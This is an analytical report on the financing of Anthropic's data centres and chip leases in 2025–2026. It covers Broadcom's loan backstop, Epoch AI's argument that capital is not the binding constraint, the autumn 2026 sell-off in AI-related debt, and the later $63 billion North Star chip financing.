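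Lenders might not have provided the full sum even at a very high interest rate. Higher interest means higher lease payments, which make a default more likely, so at some point lenders would refuse to lend rather than charge more. In that case the number of racks Anthropic got would depend on the backstop, and the interest saving would be a poor measure of the backstop's value. The sale of B shows that some investors would lend to Anthropic without a guarantor, but it is weak evidence that they would have lent $34.5 billion.

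Broadcom's involvement may partly explain even B's price. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion, so it has a strong reason to keep the racks in use after a default. If it took over the lease and kept paying, some of that money might reach the junior lenders too. Investor demand can also change quickly. In October Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to help finance its next and larger chip purchase, known as North Star (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return in US$60 billion AI chip*).

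### What the backstop costs Broadcom

The backstop affects Broadcom's finances even if Anthropic never defaults. The rating agency S&P called it a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. Broadcom's maximum exposure equals 43% of the debt it had in May.

Between early June and 10 August, the spread on Broadcom's bonds widened by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points relative to spreads for similarly rated chip companies. Bank of America linked the change to the new platform and stopped recommending that investors buy the bonds. The increase would add $20 million to $30 million to Broadcom's annual interest on a new $10 billion bond, which is small compared with the profit on tens of billions of dollars of racks.

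Broadcom could probably survive even the worst outcome in the table, a $29 billion loss. Its operations brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 May, and at that rate they would cover the loss in less than nine months. But orders would probably be falling at the same time, and five customers account for about 45% of Broadcom's revenue.

Semafor compares Broadcom to Ambac and MBIA, two companies that insured more than $1 trillion of bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. When the insurers' losses mounted and rating agencies downgraded them, the bonds they had insured lost their high ratings too. Unlike those insurers, Broadcom earns most of its money from selling chips and software, and its promise to Big Sky's lenders is small relative to its cash flow. The comparison would be more worrying if Broadcom gave similar guarantees across the whole platform, which it hopes to expand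 to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

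## August 2026: Epoch AI's conclusion and how far the case supports it

Together, the loans for the buildings and the chips come to $49.7 billion. Hutcheson's argument in the Epoch AI study, which moves from these loans to a claim about all the leading labs, has five steps:

1. Investors committed nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic announced when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion.
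2. They did so because Anthropic had promised years of payments, and because Google and Broadcom agreed to cover part of the loss if the payments stopped. Anthropic did not have to raise the full cost itself, and other labs probably won't have to either.
3. The labs have since grown. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Larger companies can promise larger payments, and lenders have more reason to believe them.
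4. The first loans establish contracts, market prices and a pool of investors. As the labs make their payments, lenders will also gain a record of repayment to judge them by.
5. Later loans can therefore be larger and cheaper, so financing is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term.

The claims about later loans are predictions, and Hutcheson makes them conditional on the early loans performing as expected.

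If the argument is right, the labs could borrow much more. The $49.7 billion is about 5.5 times Anthropic's revenue when it announced the programme. At the same multiple of its May 2026 revenue, lenders would lend about $260 billion. Even half of that would be more than three times Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

Other shortages also looked more urgent at the time. In spring 2026 compute was short even for customers who could pay. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, against a usual standard of 99.99%. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was spending much of her time looking for capacity that would be available soon. In May Matt Jacobson, who has led several investments in Anthropic, told Semafor that "Capitalism will find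 a way". Semafor listed chips, memory, energy, cooling and turbines as the remaining strains, and did not include money.

### When the lenders committed

Epoch AI writes that investors assembled much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The loan dates support this claim less than the headline total suggests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion in February and passed $30 billion by early April.

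| When lenders agreed | Debt | Share of total | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $6.2bn | 13% | About $9bn |
| April 2026 | $9.0bn | 18% | Over $30bn |
| June 2026 | $34.5bn | 69% | Over $47bn |

Only the three data centre loans from 2025 test whether investors would lend to a $9 billion company. The two April loans came after revenue had more than tripled, and the chip loan came after it had risen fivefold.

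The multiple of 5.5 is misleading because it compares debt from June 2026 with revenue from November 2025. Measured against revenue at the time, total borrowing was about 0.7 times annual revenue at the end of 2025, 0.5 times in April and 1.1 times in June. Lenders may have been willing to lend more, since investors ordered more than three times the Lake Mariner bonds on offer. But if the ratio stays near one, the labs' borrowing can quadruple each year only if their revenue does too.

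Although the $34.5 billion loan in June came late, it is still useful evidence. Anthropic promised to pay for five years, and lenders had to decide whether sales that had appeared only since the winter would last that long. Lenders will face the same decision on every large loan to a fast-growing lab. A weaker point in Epoch AI's defence is that a loan this large takes months to negotiate, so Apollo and Broadcom may have begun work on it when Anthropic was much smaller. Investors could still see the latest revenue before they signed.

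### Whose credit the lenders relied on

Only $4.5 billion of the $49.7 billion in debt, about 9%, had no support from Google or Broadcom. Investors bought this junior tranche in June 2026, and Google had promised to back all the 2025 loans once the leases began, so none of the debt was both early and unsupported. Such debt would have been the best evidence that lenders trusted a young lab.

Three months before the chip loan, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) of Columbia Business School judged in *Financing the AI Buildout* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not support large-scale infrastructure financing on their own and were in practice renting the creditworthiness of the large cloud companies. The junior tranche is a small exception to that judgment.

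Tony Wang, a portfolio manager at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, drew a similar distinction in August. Nvidia had just announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion of debt for AI infrastructure. In *Der nächste KI-Engpass ist das Kapital* ("The next AI bottleneck is capital"), Wang asks who would bear the losses if the equipment stood idle or became obsolete early. Wang argues that the deals would be important evidence that AI infrastructure is a sound investment if outside investors bore the losses, but would be closer to a manufacturer financing its own sales if Nvidia guaranteed the returns.

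Epoch AI acknowledges this dependence. Whose credit the lenders rely on does not affect the growth of compute, because a lab that needs a guarantor and has one still gets its chips.

The argument then depends on whether the guarantors can keep backing the loans as they grow. Google was still willing in July, when it backed a $15 billion financing package for a data centre for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas, according to Forkast. Broadcom is less certain. In The Information, Campbell and Pau called its backstop a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar deals because Broadcom has less money to fall back on. Its risk is also concentrated in two customers. Benzinga's *Why Broadcom CEO Hock Tan Called Anthropic and OpenAI 'Two Geniuses'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of Broadcom's six major AI chip customers that need financing. Broadcom expects both to become its largest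 buyers of custom chips.

### Money promised and money paid out

Lenders pay out the $34.5 billion for chips as the racks arrive. When Epoch AI published its study in August, deliveries had only just begun. If lenders had paid two average-sized instalments by then, they had handed over about $20 billion for chips and buildings, not $50 billion. Apollo says the payments run over several years, and about $10 billion will still be outstanding after summer 2027.

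The slow start matters less for whether money is available than for the prediction that a record of repayment will make later loans cheaper. Broadcom can plan production around a signed commitment, and lenders who have agreed to an interest rate cannot raise it if market conditions worsen. But Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner began in July 2026, so in August there was almost no repayment record. By the end of 2027, Anthropic will have made at most about a year and a half of payments on a five-year lease, and lenders will already have had to decide on much larger loans.

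Lenders also learn little from early payments about the risk that worries them most. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, according to Semafor. It could make its first lease payments from that money even if its sales disappointed. Lenders would learn more from seeing Anthropic keep paying during a fall in demand or after a rival had overtaken its models, but Anthropic cannot schedule either event.

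Interest rates on loans secured by AI chips fell from about 15% in 2023 to below 6% by March 2026 as the market grew, according to *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, by the newsletter writer abhcm. This partly supports the prediction that loans will get cheaper. However, the early loans were rated below investment grade and the later ones were investment grade, so lenders accepted lower rates partly because the loans were less risky. A borrower that already relies on a strong guarantor would find it harder to lower its rates in the same way.

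### Deals that went less well

All of Anthropic's loans closed, but a study of completed loans cannot show how many other loans were refused or how many projects never reached a lender. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic during most of this period, but its experience with financing was more mixed.

In 2025 OpenAI tried to build its own data centres. Its staff looked for sites that could each support between 800 MW and 1.2 GW, and its executives considered setting up a separate company to build the campuses and lease them back. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, drawing on reporting by The Information, says OpenAI found it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow on its own. Lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 GW together. OpenAI's weak credit therefore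 kept it from owning the data centres and led to months of negotiation, but it is not clear that OpenAI got less compute as a result.

OpenAI's plan for its own chip ran into similar trouble in spring 2026. The first phase would cost about $18 billion. Broadcom, the chip's co-developer, would not finance production unless Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips, and Microsoft had not agreed, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. The Japanese investor SoftBank also had to cut a planned loan secured on OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion. Lenders could not reliably value a private company, so they offered less instead of simply asking for a higher rate.

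By October the chip plan looked more promising. *Broadcom plans US$50 billion financing for OpenAI chips, WSJ says*, in The Business Times, reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips, with Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks. If that loan closes, it will be good evidence that the method works for a second lab. But it would involve the same supplier and two of the same lenders, and the talks came months after Broadcom's refusal.

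OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, even though financing was available. Abilene is the main site of Stargate, the $500 billion programme they announced with SoftBank in January 2025. The expansion would have added nearly 1 GW to the 1.2 GW already under way. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that the parties had drawn up the documents and secured the financing, but abandoned the plan after OpenAI's cash flow forecasts changed.

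On a narrow reading, Abilene supports Epoch AI's conclusion, since lenders were ready to fund the project. But that funding was of no use without a customer willing to commit to years of rent. Palladium argues that the United States has plenty of capital, around 40% of the world's shares by one measure, but no standard way of directing it to compute. Each deal is a special arrangement that depends on the finances of a few companies, so a change in one company's plans can stop a project that investors want to fund.

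### The earlier case that capital was scarce

Several people had reached the opposite conclusion before Epoch AI published its study. In January 2026, World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* described finance, "not chips or power", as the emerging binding constraint. It relied mainly on the scale of data centre investment, which forecasts by JPMorgan and McKinsey implied would be about $1 trillion a year. That scale alone does not show that lenders will refuse to fund the investment.

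In April Andrew Sobko, chief executive of the computing company Argentum AI, said in SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI's infrastructure race isn't silicon or power* (2026) that "Capital was always the constraint." He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Argentum sells a solution to that problem. It signs customers to fixed-price contracts lasting several years, collects 15% to 25% in advance and borrows against the contracts. Argentum reported $50 billion of interest from customers but only about $1.5 billion of recently closed deals. The gap might reflect a shortage of finance, but expressions of interest aren't binding, so many of the customers may never have been ready to sign.

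The Information's panel, introduced with the claim that capital was the main bottleneck, was partner content, a form of sponsored publishing. Its speakers were less definite than its title. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always finance contracts with investment-grade customers. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build while demand appears much faster.

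Broadcom expressed a similar worry when it announced the June loan. Won Kim, who runs its AI infrastructure partnerships, said in Apollo's press release that demand for compute was growing faster than traditional capital markets could accommodate. On 11 August, the day before Epoch AI's study appeared, The Next Web's *Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom alone* named capital and local consent as the new binding constraints. It noted that Nvidia had brought in its six financial partners after months of underwriting customers alone.

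Most of these speakers had something to sell or money to raise, but Jacobson had a financial interest too, as an investor in Anthropic. The speakers' positions are also closer to Epoch AI's than they appear in the headlines. Robbins, Van Nieuwerburgh and Hutcheson all describe a market in which money is plentiful for contracts backed by a strong company and much harder to get without that backing. The disagreement is about how many more contracts the strong companies can back.

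### What 20 gigawatts would cost

The June loan was the first transaction on a platform that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone designed to support more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028. Epoch AI treats the platform as a sign that the market is growing. The platform's capacity target can also be used to estimate how much the June deal would have to be scaled up.

At the prices of Anthropic's loans, the sum is:

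- Chips: 20 GW × $34.5 billion = $690 billion
- Buildings: 20 GW × $10.6 billion = $212 billion
- Total: about $900 billion

The largest uncertainty is the price of the chips, because $34.5 billion per gigawatt is an upper limit. The five data centres have room for 1.43 GW, and if the June racks filled all of it, chips would cost about $24 billion per gigawatt. The table compares these figures with three independent estimates.

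| Basis | Chips and IT equipment per GW | Buildings and power per GW | Total for 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loans, chips for 1 GW | $34.5bn | $10.6bn | $902bn |
| Anthropic's loans, chips for 1.43 GW | $24.2bn | $10.6bn | $695bn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus | $28bn | $13bn | $820bn |
| Epoch AI's typical data centre | $38bn combined | | $760bn |
| Jensen Huang's highest figure | $50bn combined | | $1,000bn |

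OpenAI's chip project suggests a lower price. The Decoder gives its cost as up to $180 billion for 10 GW, or $360 billion for 20 GW, but this covers only chip production, while the racks in the June loan also include networking. Construction probably costs more than $212 billion, because the developers' loans do not cover the full cost of every building. A reasonable range for the total is $700 billion to $1 trillion.

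The labs do not have to borrow all of this, since they can also use revenue and money from shareholders. If most of it were debt, it would be very large compared with recent forecasts. Spread over the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028, $900 billion is about $360 billion a year. JPMorgan expects all AI and data centre financing to total roughly $300 billion a year over the next five years, according to Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom*. But such forecasts have often been too low. JPMorgan's estimate of the five largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 rose by $173 billion during the year.

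Most of the money would also be needed late in the period. Broadcom plans to deliver chips for 5 GW to Anthropic in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028, along with 5 GW for OpenAI in 2028, according to 龙's article *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At the June price, lenders would have to provide about $170 billion for chips in 2027, five times the June loan, and $520 billion in 2028, fifteen times the loan.

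Anthropic's payments would grow just as fast. Leasing 15 GW of chips on the June terms would cost it about $120 billion a year, more than two and a half times its run-rate revenue in May 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about 48% of its revenue on compute. If it spent that share on these leases alone, leaving out buildings, power and its cloud contracts, it would need revenue of $250 billion a year, about five times its run rate in May. Its revenue had just grown fivefold in five months, so the target is not absurd, but lenders would have to commit before they knew whether Anthropic would reach it.

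If Anthropic came to expect slower growth, it would probably order fewer chips, so demand would limit compute. Finance would limit it if Anthropic expected the sales and lenders did not. Guarantees are most valuable in that situation, but Broadcom could not guarantee 20 GW of chips by itself. With the same level of protection as in June, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. Broadcom's operations were generating about $42 billion in cash a year in spring 2026. Even if that figure tripled, a $580 billion guarantee would equal more than four years of cash, compared with less than nine months for the June loan. Lenders would have to accept much more of the risk, or Google and others would have to guarantee chips as well as buildings.

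These sums do not contradict Hutcheson's near-term conclusion, but they suggest that the near term may end as early as 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI itself argues, in a separate article on who uses the world's AI chips, that the leading labs can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the total, but that total spending would then have to accelerate. With AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, it expects this acceleration to require "dramatic economic changes". Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sees the limit as closer. He said in October that his company was overcoming its shortages of silicon wafers and memory, and that capital would be its biggest constraint, according to Yong in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

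## September to November 2026: lenders grow wary of AI debt

Tan was speaking as AI debt prices fell sharply. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reported that investors had begun selling AI companies' bonds along with their shares in October because they doubted that data centres would earn enough, soon enough, to justify the borrowing. The loans in Epoch AI's study had closed by then, so the fall did not threaten them directly, but it tested Hutcheson's prediction that later loans would be larger and cheaper.

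### How prices fell

Signs of trouble had appeared before October. SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, and their price fell quickly enough to stun lenders, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). In late September SoftBank had to pay nearly 10% to borrow a record $11 billion. Oracle gave notice that it might defer payments on a New Mexico data centre if the project ran late, and confusion over OpenAI's revenue projections followed.

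CoreWeave's shares then lost more than a quarter of their value in the week to 16 October. Its bonds also fell sharply, to prices that implied a more than 60% chance of default. The company had $72 billion of liabilities, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. CoreWeave leases buildings for 15 years or more, fills them with AI chips and rents out the capacity for shorter periods to customers such as Meta and Microsoft. If those customers leave, it still owes rent on the buildings.

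About $4 billion of CoreWeave's debt traded below 80 cents on the dollar, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026). A bond's *yield* is the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it until the borrower repays, so the yield rises when the price falls. A five-year bond that pays 9% interest yields 9% at full price but about 15% at 80 cents, because the buyer also gains 20 cents when the bond is repaid. The borrower pays nothing extra on the old bond, but it can no longer sell a new one at 9%.

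CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, called the market's behaviour irrational. In a memo, he argued that the company's signed contracts would more than cover its debts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*. Those contracts would reassure lenders only if CoreWeave could deliver the capacity on time and its customers kept paying.

The price of debt tied to individual projects fell too. In 2025 banks lent $38 billion for two Oracle data centres, in Texas and Wisconsin, and some of that debt traded at about 90 cents on the dollar or less. Oracle had planned to use profits from the Wisconsin site to help repay the Texas loan, but the Wisconsin site now looks unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the debt is due. Some of the debt for the New Mexico site sold for about 80 cents on the dollar.

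Around the start of November, Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* counted at least 18 data centre financings with yields of 10% or more. In a new deal in this range, the neocloud Volta wanted to borrow $5 billion for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the high interest rate and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest to attract buyers, which pushed the yield above 11%.

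At 11%, interest on $5 billion is about $550 million a year. At the 6.2% that Hut 8 agreed to pay for River Bend in April, it would be $310 million. Some of that gap reflects River Bend's investment-grade rating and Google's guarantee. Even so, a connection to Anthropic was not enough to get a new borrower a low interest rate in October.

### Doubts about revenue

On 14 October the research firm Gartner published an estimate that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced investment, financing costs and a 12% return on capital. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). If investment continues at the planned pace, owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030.

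The size of the gap depends heavily on the end date. Gartner expects investment of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, with annual spending approaching $2 trillion in 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*. A data centre that opens in late 2030 adds its cost to total investment but almost nothing to total income by that date, although it may collect rent for another 15 years. Gartner acknowledges that owners might reach the 12% return as early as the end of 2032.

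Gartner also assumes that no more than 30% of spending on AI products will go towards data centres and chips. Anthropic spent about 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If data centre owners received 48% of all AI spending, Gartner's $3.6 trillion would rise to about $5.8 trillion, still far below $8.5 trillion. The true share is probably lower than Anthropic's, because many customers buy AI through software companies that pass only part of the money to a lab.

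Lenders can also be repaid in full when owners earn much less than 12%. A project that returns 8% would disappoint shareholders but could still cover a 6% loan, so the $4.9 trillion gap is not a forecast of defaults. The danger for lenders is that disappointed shareholders stop investing, which leaves less equity to absorb losses on the next project.

Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, went further in a CNBC interview on 19 October, saying there was already more compute than demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. That is hard to reconcile with the shortages of spring 2026 and the rise of more than 40% in short-notice chip rental prices. But Lovelock also pointed out that AI companies give away much of their computing in free products. Chips can therefore be fully in use without earning enough to cover their cost.

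Gartner is most pessimistic about neoclouds. It predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030 because spending on rented AI infrastructure will grow too slowly for them to recover the cost of their current chips before newer ones replace them. Many would merge or be bought rather than close. Their lenders might lose money, but most of the chips would still be available.

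### Customers who can cancel

Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, money managers and private equity executives who had worked on data centre financings. All said raising money had become much harder within a few months. A major reason was that customers often have the right to cancel.

One hedge fund turned down a deal after learning that the customer could withdraw if the project was more than three months late. Lawyers at a large firm had seen contracts that let customers leave after delays of 180 days or more. TeraWulf had warned its investors of a similar risk a year earlier. Lenders may be taking these clauses more seriously now because delays have become common. In late November S&P downgraded the bonds of one developer, Edged Compute, after power transmission problems delayed the opening of its Chicago data centre until 2028.

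Few data centre bonds are free of this risk. Barclays counted 27 and found that only two were for fully operational sites, according to a market commentary on Freedom Bunker.

### What higher interest rates do to a fixed rent

At the start of 2026 the highest-rated data centre bonds yielded less than 5%. By October similar bonds yielded close to 7%, according to Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley. She said that selling such bonds becomes much harder as borrowing costs approach 8%.

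Suppose a developer borrows the full $10 billion cost of a data centre, and a long lease brings in $800 million a year after running costs. At 5%, interest costs $500 million a year, which leaves the developer $300 million. At 7%, interest is $700 million and leaves $100 million, and at 8% it uses up the full $800 million.

Lenders would probably limit the debt before that point. If they insist that the rent be at least 1.3 times the interest, the project can carry the full $10 billion of debt at 5% but only about $8.8 billion at 7%. At 7%, shareholders must supply the other $1.2 billion, or the developer cannot build.

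A developer that has not yet signed a lease can pass higher interest costs on to the lab by asking for more rent. A lab growing as fast as Anthropic can manage the extra cost. Two more percentage points of interest on the $10.6 billion that developers borrowed per gigawatt would add about $0.2 billion a year. On a chip loan like Big Sky, the same increase would raise yearly payments from about $8.2 billion to $8.6 billion. This would hurt developers with fixed rents much more than it would slow the labs.

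Part of the increase had nothing to do with AI. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.1% in early December, according to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links higher interest rates to the conflict in the Middle East, which has raised energy prices, and to growing concern about government debt. It adds that AI investment may also be raising interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. If so, the labs' borrowing slightly raises the interest rates that they and other borrowers pay.

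### Lenders with no room left

Lenders can also refuse to lend more at any interest rate, because most large investors cap how much they lend to any one company, and many cap how much they lend to a whole sector.

Suppose an insurer with $50 billion to invest limits its exposure to any single company's credit to 1%, or $500 million. It already owns $300 million of Google's bonds and $150 million of data centre bonds that Google guarantees. It can then buy only $50 million more of debt that depends on Google's credit, even if the debt offers a better interest rate.

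Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, made this point about the whole market, suggesting that developers may find it easier to get an investment-grade guarantee than to find buyers for more debt that relies on the same few guarantors. This is a serious problem for Epoch AI's argument. In August the open question was whether Google and Broadcom would keep giving guarantees. Even if they do, each new guarantee uses up some of the exposure to Google or Broadcom that lenders are willing to take on.

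Banks face a similar problem with timing. They often make a large loan planning to sell it, or to pay another investor to take the risk, so that they can lend again. An executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg that this can now take five months and that the bank was close to its limit for the sector. A bank with a $10 billion limit that needs five months to pass on each loan's risk can lend about $24 billion a year, compared with $60 billion if it needed only two months. Some insurers that usually share this risk had also reached or nearly reached their limits, according to a survey by Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker.

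In November, QTS, a data centre company owned by Blackstone, hoped to borrow $800 million but settled for about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. Some investors thought the interest rate was too low. Others had little room for more QTS debt because they had already bought it several times.

QTS was an unusually strong borrower. The commentary on Freedom Bunker identifies the company selling the debt as QTS Thunder, a special purpose vehicle whose loans KBRA had rated A+ in July. Its 12 data centres were finished and fully leased to investment-grade technology companies, with an average of about 15 years left on the leases, so lenders had little reason for the usual worries about delays and unreliable tenants.

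Blackstone could probably have raised more by offering a higher interest rate, but it was reluctant to set an expensive precedent. An extra half a percentage point on $800 million would have cost only $4 million a year. If investors had then demanded the same increase as the vehicle refinanced its roughly $7.6 billion of debt, the cost would have risen to $38 million a year. The precedent could also have raised borrowing costs for Blackstone's many other companies.

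The failed part of the sale did not stop any construction, because QTS had wanted the money to replace an existing bank loan. It is also weak evidence that investors as a whole had run out of money, since the $800 million was only about 0.4% of what companies had raised the year before in this part of the market, where borrowers sell debt privately to insurers and asset managers. But it does show that a borrower can reach the limit of what a small group of lenders will lend it. Blackstone is also one of the main backers of Anthropic's chip loans, which are far larger.

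In November, Goldman Sachs concluded that market saturation was "the primary constraint" on AI debt, although borrowing had become more expensive, according to a summary by its sales staff quoted on Freedom Bunker.

### The loan for Anthropic's site in Texas

The same commentary mentions lenders "stuck with" a loan for an Anthropic data centre in Texas. This is the Hubbard site that Google agreed in July to back. The developer, Nexus Data Centers, received a credit line and a $14 billion *bridge loan*, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. With $1.3 billion from the investment firm Eagle Point, the package came to about $16 billion, according to *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026).

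The banks, led by Morgan Stanley, meant to hold this debt only temporarily. In August they planned to refinance it by selling bonds once Nexus had drawn the money, according to Realtid's *Bankernas AI-larm* ("The banks' AI alarm"). Bankers expected the bonds to be rated below investment grade, because Google's backstop would take effect only when the data centre was complete. Google was to receive about 20% of the project in return for the backstop.

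According to Freedom Bunker, roughly one new data centre bond below investment grade was issued each week in the summer, but none from the end of September to mid-November. The banks therefore plausibly still hold most of the loan. "Stuck" is a stronger claim, and the commentary gives no amount and describes no failed sale to support it. The banks may be waiting for better prices.

The delayed bond sale matters less to Anthropic than to the banks. Lenders had already committed the construction money, so work at Hubbard should not stop. But $14 billion of bank lending remains tied up there, which could limit how much the banks lend to the next developer. By August, the banks had also spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on projects linked to Oracle.

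Some lenders still financed Anthropic's sites. TeraWulf announced its Google-backed construction loan for the Kentucky data centre on 4 November, in the middle of the sell-off.

### Circular financing and the Bank of England

On 26 November the Bank of England, which monitors risks to Britain's financial system, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In *circular financing*, the same companies act as one another's investors, suppliers and customers. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI lab that spends the money on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company can then report $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid. newmoney's *AI* explains that such deals make it harder to judge the real demand for AI and to tell who would bear the losses.

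Anthropic has relationships of this kind. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, and it has committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon through 2036. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, expects rating agencies to consider these circular relationships when they rate Anthropic. Such arrangements pay for real chips, so they can increase compute as long as suppliers are willing to invest. But a fall in demand for AI would hurt the lab, its supplier and its investor together, because the supplier and the investor may be the same company.

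The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees that support special purpose vehicles, such as Google's for Anthropic's data centres. The Bank warned that they could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It also said that some private credit funds had become choosier about data centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

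The Bank is concerned that trouble in AI could spread through the financial system, which is a separate question from whether AI companies can borrow. So far it has found only limited effects on other markets, and it expects AI companies to need more finance in 2027. JPMorgan forecasts that AI-related companies will sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds that year, up from $368 billion in 2026.

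### Who could still borrow in early December

By 2 December the sell-off had affected borrowers very differently. The table uses Reuters' figures for the rise in spreads over the previous three months. The last column shows what each rise would add to the yearly interest on $1 billion of new debt.

| Borrower | Rise in spread | Extra interest per year on $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 0.15 points | $1.5m |
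| Chipmakers (median) | 0.30 points | $3.0m |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases to Amazon | 0.61 points | $6.1m |
| Data centre projects (median) | 1.18 points | $11.8m |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $17.8m |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 points | $29.0m |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds (median) | 5.57 points | $55.7m |

The strongest companies borrowed more than ever. Hyperscalers had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026, more than 2.5 times their 2025 total. On 1 December, Amazon announced plans to raise another $13 billion through convertible notes. Broadcom announced a $63 billion chip financing for Anthropic in late October, and SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for access to chips in November.

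Oracle, SoftBank and Volta could still borrow, but it cost them much more. Mostly weaker companies lost access to finance, and usually only to some kinds. Firmus, SB Energy and AirTrunk postponed plans to sell shares to the public. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5%, and the company said it planned to avoid borrowing that way again through 2027 at such rates. Lenders who distrusted CoreWeave as a company were still willing to finance its chips, and it expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on its next loan secured by Nvidia chips, which would cover more than 90% of the related spending.

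Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week. Share prices had partly recovered by late November, but Reuters' figures showed no comparable recovery in data centre debt. Broadcom, whose guarantee supports Anthropic's chip loans, had the highest median spread of the five large chipmakers Reuters examined, at 1.23 percentage points. That premium is still modest, but lenders were charging it before Broadcom had taken on most of the guarantees its plans would require.

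## October and November 2026: a larger chip loan and the demand for guarantees

On 26 October 2026, during the sell-off, Broadcom announced a $63 billion financing for another batch of Anthropic's chips. The deal, Project North Star, is the closest repeat so far of the June loan, with the same supplier, customer, type of chip and basic structure, including the five-year lease. Hutcheson had predicted that later loans would be larger and cheaper, but North Star was larger without being cheaper.

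### The terms compared

The table takes the June loan's amounts and interest rates from Quartz (2026) and others. The North Star figures come from press reports and from terms that Broadcom disclosed.

| | Big Sky (June) | North Star (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $34.5bn | $63bn |
| Computing capacity | More than 1 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| Senior debt | $30bn | About $43.5bn |
| Junior share | 13% | About 30% |
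| Junior interest rate | 8.5% | 10% |
| Share guaranteed by Broadcom | About 85% | About 70% |
| Broadcom's maximum liability | $29bn | About $43bn |

In mid-October the press still described a $60 billion deal. Mint, summarising the Financial Times, reported about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. The final senior debt was about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). That leaves about $19.5 billion of the $63 billion total, which is $1.5 billion more than the junior debt Mint reported. The companies published no breakdown, so this extra $1.5 billion could be junior debt or money from another source.

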